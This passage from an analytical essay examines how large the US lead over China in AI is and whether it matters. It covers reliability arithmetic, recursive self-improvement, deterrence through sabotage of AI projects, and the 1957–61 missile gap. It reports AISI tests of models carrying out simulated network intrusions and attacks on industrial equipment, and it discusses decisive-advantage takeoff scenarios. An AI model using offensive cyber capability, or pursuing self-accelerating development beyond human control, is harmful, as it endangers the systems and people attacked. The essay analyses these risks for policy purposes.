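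If all the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, those averages would correspond to about 95.3 and 97.6 percent reliability per step. Opus 4.6 would then be expected to finish 22 percent of its attempts and Mythos Preview 46 percent. Both finished less often, as expected if a few steps are much harder than the rest, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure.

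A second simulation, Cooling Tower, shows how one obstacle can hide other abilities. It tests attacks on industrial equipment, but Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure revealed little about its skill with the equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10, a change that anyone watching only for new model names would have missed.

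The threshold also depends on the attacker's budget and the defences. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An attacker who can try again without getting caught can succeed with a less reliable model, since a 3 percent chance per attempt becomes nearly 50 percent over 20 independent attempts. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that can take over one of these networks may therefore fail against a well-defended one.

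In the July tests described earlier, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on the same network. If the conditions were comparable, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and completed about three-quarters as many steps as the first version of Mythos Preview. The gap with Mythos Preview looks moderate when measured in steps, but Opus 4.6, at 16 steps, never finished.

### A straight line and an exponential

Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on what one measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by roughly the same number of points each year since 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, has grown exponentially. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon before comparing the two trends.

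The formulas above explain how both can be true. Once a model is reliable, each extra ECI point cuts its error rate per step by about the same percentage. The length of the tasks it can complete is inversely proportional to that error rate, so it also grows by a roughly constant percentage. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models complete 80 percent of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At 14 ECI points a year, that is one doubling every five points, which implies a slope between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI. This check is rough because METR measures tasks by the time people need, not by the number of steps.

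At that pace, a six-month lead amounts to seven ECI points, or the ability to complete tasks 2.7 times as long. If errors were equally likely at every step, a model's success rate on any given long task would rise quickly, from 20 to 80 percent in about a year, but that is still twice as long as the lead.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of maths problems, rose even faster. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 percent at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise about 16 points in those 14 months. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, that rise would take a model's score from 5 percent to only about 63 percent. Developers' focus on maths may explain part of the difference.

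The two FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 percent overall would have meant only about 9 percent on the rest. But such errors would have kept any model well below 97.6 percent on the original set.

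### What the same lead can span

The first table shows how a constant lead can produce a gap in ability that widens and then narrows. Suppose the follower is always six months behind. When the leader finishes the 32-step task 3 percent of the time, the follower practically never does, so neither can do it dependably. Six months later, the leader succeeds 45 percent of the time and the follower 3 percent. A year after that, the figures are 96 and 84 percent, and both can do the task.

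Outsiders don't know where the important thresholds lie. AISI warns that its trends don't show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The longest task in its set of shorter cyber tests takes an expert 12 hours. The best models almost always complete the longest tasks in that set, so the tests can't measure how reliability falls on tasks that take longer still. Developers can test unreleased models and see their own loss curves, but the GPT-3 example shows that they can misjudge thresholds too.

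Suppose six abilities matter strategically, and the leader is equally likely to reach each of them at any time in the next five years, independently of the others. If the follower is six months behind, then on any given day after the first six months there is about a 47 percent chance that the leader has at least one of these abilities that the follower lacks. With a 12-month lead, the chance is about 74 percent after the first year. Even an analyst who knew that the lead was exactly six months could therefore do little better than guess whether the leader had such an ability. This calculation doesn't address whether having one first would be decisive.

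## Whether a lead of months decides anything, and the risk of acting on the figure

An AI lead would settle the contest between two countries if it gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to dominate the world. Having one important ability before a rival does falls far short of that. President Donald Trump seems to think a lead in AI would be enough, having said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard objects that people who talk this way rarely say what the lead is in, how large it must be or how long it must last, and that they assert rather than show how a slightly better model leads to military domination.

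Bostrom argues that the effect of a lead depends on how long it is compared with the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a developer six months ahead finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several developers go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or a few years, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible. A takeoff as short as six months is hard to imagine unless AI greatly speeds up its own development.

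### What feedback does to a six-month lead

Suppose two developers improve their models in generations of equal size, each of which now takes six months, and the follower starts six months behind. Without feedback, the follower always trails by one generation. With feedback, each generation helps to build the next, which takes, say, a quarter less time (6 months, then 4.5, then 3.4 and so on). The follower gets the same speed-up six months later. In a third case, the speed-up stops once a generation takes three months, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

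| Month | Gap without feedback | Gap if a generation takes at least three months | Gap with unlimited feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 generation | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 22 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In all three cases the follower reaches each generation exactly six months after the leader. An analyst measuring the observed lag would report six months throughout, with no sign in the last column that the leader was pulling away. The lead grows only in the sense that six months come to contain more progress. (The last column can't continue for long, because by month 24 a new generation would take no time at all.)

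The lead can also grow in months if the leader gets a larger speed-up than the follower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast once AI does much of the work. Without copying, the follower would then need almost 23 months to do what the leader does in a year, and a six-month lead would grow to about 17 months over that year.

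### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if nobody added more chips or researchers. The condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so 1 percent more effort eventually gives 1 percent more efficiency. The first term, the return to research, is therefore 1. The third term is about 6.5, because the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). To meet the condition, the second term must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make research at least 15 percent more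 productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by that much.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect at about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to that rate. The product of the three terms is then about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

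This conclusion depends heavily on the same uncertain rate of algorithmic progress that affects estimates of the lead. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind that estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean at most about 4 percent per point. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore unproven, but the calculation does not rule it out.

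More direct evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August. More use of AI in research is not yet evidence of faster research, because the extra work may go into less important ideas.

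The AI Futures Project expects the feedback to become very strong. In its takeoff model, a thousandfold increase in top research talent makes progress 25 times as fast. At that pace, a leader six months ahead would make more than 12 years of progress, measured at today's rate, before the follower reached the same starting point. A leader two months ahead would make more than four years of progress. The AI Futures Project therefore argues that small differences in how well the United States enforces chip controls could determine which country dominates the future. However, nobody has observed anything close to a 25-fold speed-up.

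Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues, without relying on such an extreme speed-up, that an advantage in compute compounds into an advantage in algorithms as models do more of the research. If America had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible, China would have no equivalent of the American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic wrote this scenario to support particular policies, and it includes no calculation of how fast the advantage would compound.

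### Limits on the feedback

The speed-up depends on the slowest part of the research, which is probably the experiments, since they need chips. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so quadrupling a developer's compute would only double its research speed.

Feedback can also stop after a spurt. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to zero, the total only halves, and any further gains must come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where a program can easily check whether a change worked, as when AI makes existing software run faster. New model designs are harder to check because their benefits may appear only in large runs.

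For the same reason, AI could improve quickly at research on algorithms without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible world of rapid breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in work that is harder to check. A country could then be years ahead by the measures its labs use but only slightly ahead in logistics or military planning.

In August 2025, before much of this evidence existed, METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance and the median forecaster 8 percent. Both probabilities are low, but high enough to warrant a government's attention.

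### Why a better model may not be enough

A leader that pulls ahead still has to turn its models into power over a rival. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a new AI ability in targeting, drone swarms or finding software flaws "in weeks, not years". That is plausible for cyberattacks, since the model does the work itself, but a better drone design only helps once a factory has built thousands of drones and soldiers have learned to use them.

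Economic adoption has been slow so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. A six-month lead is short compared with these three-year periods. Anthropic itself grants that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and more widely, and this happens in one of its two scenarios for 2028.

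The number of AI workers a country can run also matters. Parrack puts the US compute advantage over China at 9 to 1, so with equally good models the US could run about nine times as many. If China put half of its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units to 0.5, taking China's total as one unit). Parrack concludes that the real American advantage is compute, which China would need years to match, rather than a research lead of a few months.

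The number of copies of an older model needed to match a better one depends on the task. In the earlier example of a 32-step task, a six-month lead raised the chance of success from 3 to 45 percent. A country with the older model would need about 20 independent attempts to do as well, if failed attempts did little harm and it could recognise success. A year later, when the two models succeed 84 and 96 percent of the time, two attempts with the older one are enough. A large advantage in chips can therefore outweigh six months of progress in some periods and not in others.

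Defenders get better models too. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. A leader that gives defenders early access can repair its own systems before an attacker has an equally capable model. This makes the lead valuable for protection rather than domination. The benefit shrinks if the follower's defenders can buy access to the leader's models or copy them.

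The leader would also have to deal with its rival's nuclear weapons. China could still retaliate against an attack unless the United States could find and disable nearly all of China's missiles, or intercept them. AI might help with this, but the sensors and interceptors would take years to build. History also gives some reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin or building its own bomb. One can reply that the American government chose not to use its full advantage, and that advanced AI could be useful in many more ways than a bomb.

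Finally, the follower might steal the leader's model. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can close most of it overnight by copying model weights (the trained parameters) or algorithmic secrets. A six-month lead would then last only until the first successful theft. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, which is another reason to think a lead in compute will last longer than a lead in models.

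A lead of a few months could still be decisive, but only if AI speeds up research a great deal, the supply of chips does not limit that speedup too soon, and the leader turns the results into something its rival can neither copy nor withstand. The evidence for the first condition is incomplete, and the other two are supported mostly by argument.

### How much of a lead one can spend

Governments and companies have to make decisions before they know any of this. Amodei wants developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But he says democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Qian, who quotes this passage, went to Washington and asked people who wanted a larger lead before slowing down, "How far ahead is far ahead?" Nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit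 answer is always "the larger, the better", so getting further ahead could become a permanent argument against regulation.

Some arithmetic can narrow the question. If the leader runs at a fraction *s* of its normal speed and the follower at a fraction *f* of its own, where both normally progress equally fast,

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (*f* − *s*)

If Chinese labs don't slow down at all, American labs can delay their own progress only by the length of their lead before China catches up. Suppose the lead in finished models is nine months, the central estimate from the earlier calculation. If American labs slow to half speed, China draws level after 18 months, and American progress has been delayed by nine months. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 36 months, but the total delay would still be nine months.

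Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A nine-month lead is shorter than that, but Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models and would probably slow down if American labs did. If Chinese labs fell to three-quarters speed while American labs ran at half speed, the lead would last 36 months and allow 18 months of delay. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, but ChinaTalk similarly argues that slowing down would shrink the American lead without necessarily eliminating it.

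The effect of a slowdown also depends on its form. A cut in compute shortens the lead less than it might seem to, because the formula for the lead contains a logarithm. If American labs permanently gave up half of their training compute but kept growing it at the usual rate, they would lose about three months of their lead once and keep the rest. A limit on the growth rate would shorten the lead further every year. A steadier pace may also lose less time than a comparison with full speed suggests, since full speed leads to accidents. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

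Uncertainty about the lead reduces how much of it a cautious government can use. For finished models, the earlier 90 percent range was 6 to 13 months. A government that wanted to be 95 percent sure of staying ahead could plan on only six months of delay, assuming China doesn't slow down. If it relied on the estimate built from chips and algorithms, with a range of 2 to 28 months, it could plan on only two. Better measurement would therefore let a cautious government slow down for longer, even if the lead stayed the same.

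Qian's question still has no complete answer, because the answer also depends on what the lead is for. A government that fears a rival will get a new cyber weapon first needs enough time to fix its own software, while one that fears permanent domination might think no lead is large enough. IFP proposes to avoid the problem by tying a slowdown to particular research activities instead. Policymakers would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and if a lab crossed a threshold, they would encourage it to move resources to safety research or to serving customers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on self-improving AI in a second essay. Either rule would target the feedback that could make a small lead decisive, but a government would still have to judge whether its rival was obeying a similar limit.

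### Acting before a rival gets there

A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might try to stop it by force. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides and they could agree on its likely result without fighting. Two of his answers apply to AI.

Private information is one reason states fight when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and both know that A would win 60 percent of the time. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30, so both prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. Now suppose A thinks it would win 80 percent of the time, while B thinks A would win only 50 percent. A expects 70 from war and demands at least that much, but B expects 40 and so offers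 A at most 60, and they fight. Sharing what they know could prevent this, but each gains from appearing stronger than it is, so neither believes the other. AI developers likewise have reasons both to boast and to hide their best models.

His other answer is that states can't always commit to a bargain, which can cause war even if they agree on all the facts. Suppose the follower in AI would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 10 percent chance once the leader's advantage matures, and that fighting takes 10 points from each side. The follower can expect 50 − 10 = 40 by fighting now. If it waits, the leader will never have to concede more than 20, because the leader could get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting. The leader may sincerely promise 40 today, but nothing would make it keep that promise later. In this example, the follower gains from preventive action if its chance of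 winning would otherwise fall by more than 20 points, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

The follower usually doesn't know whether the lead will become decisive. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that its chance of winning will fall by 40 points, and that otherwise nothing will change, it gains from acting if 40 × *q* is greater than 20, which means it must think a decisive lead is more likely than not. But if the two sides would lose only 4 points in total from covert sabotage, a probability above 10 percent is enough. Uncertainty about the lead is therefore more dangerous when the two sides would lose little from an attack.

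Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think this danger could produce stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, a state wouldn't try to gain dominance through superintelligent AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could do so covertly, through open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by physically attacking data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist rather than calling for attacks.

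States have sabotaged one another's strategic projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But none of these cases involved two well-matched rivals deterring each other. Deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

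Detecting a rival's progress is the harder part. A spy satellite can find a large data center, but an advance like the step to reasoning models doesn't require a new one. A state that waited for visible evidence might act too late, but if it acted on suspicion, it might attack a project that was far from superintelligence.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that if AI projects become well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat is a missile strike, which would make the situation "dangerously unstable". Parrack and IFP want American labs to improve their security so that China can't steal their models, but better security would also remove the mildest ways for China to stop a project it feared.

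The wide range makes all of this worse if each side plans for its own worst case. Suppose both governments accept the estimate of 2 to 28 months. American officials worry that the lead is only two months, so they speed up research and tighten controls on chips. Chinese officials worry that it is 28 months and growing, so they prepare to steal or sabotage what they can't match. They act as if they disagreed by more than two years, even though they accept the same estimate. Each side will then see the other's actions as confirmation of its fears. This is close to the opposite of Fearon's case of overconfident states, and more caution doesn't help because both sides are already acting out of caution.

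### The missile gap of 1957–61

The United States once acted on a missile gap that did not exist. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop published especially alarming figures in 1958. The government's own forecasts appeared in secret National Intelligence Estimates, which combined the views of the CIA, the armed services and other agencies.

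| Date of the estimate | Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers expected | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Alsop | 1,000 | 1961 |
| August 1958 | National Intelligence Estimate | 500 | 1961 or 1962 |
| Early 1960 | National Intelligence Estimate | 140–200 | mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate | 50–100 | mid-1961 |
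| September 1961 | National Intelligence Estimate | 10–25 | September 1961 |

The Soviet Union actually had about four operational ICBM launchers in 1961, not counting those at its test site. The United States had several dozen ICBMs.

The early forecasts were so high partly because analysts worked out how many missiles Soviet industry could build, then assumed that it would build them. They had little other evidence, since American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet ICBM was expensive and clumsy, and Khrushchev chose to wait for a better one. An estimate of an AI lead based on chip counts has the same weakness, because it shows what a country could train rather than what it has trained.

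The agencies' disagreement was also a poor guide to the error. In August 1960 their figures for mid-1961 ranged from 50 to 200, and the lowest was still about 12 times too high. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest figure, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The estimates fell sharply only after American satellites began to photograph Soviet territory in August 1960.

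By then the gap had become a political issue. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In February 1961 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, but the administration still expanded the missile programme, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that American nuclear forces were superior to the Soviet Union's. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The false figure wasn't the only cause of these decisions, but its effects continued after it was corrected.

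The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Americans in the late 1950s were wrong about who was ahead, whereas nearly all the evidence today indicates that the United States is ahead of China, and the dispute is about how far. Governments can also learn much more about a rival's AI than they could about its missiles in 1958, when no American could test a Soviet missile. British and American testers ran Kimi K3 themselves.

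But that openness covers only models a rival has released. Satellite photographs of launchers ended the missile gap, but there is no equivalent for AI because a better training method can't be photographed. Missiles also don't help engineers design the next missile, so a mistake about their number in 1958 did not compound. If AI speeds up its own development, governments may have less time to correct a mistaken estimate than the four years it took them to count Soviet missiles.
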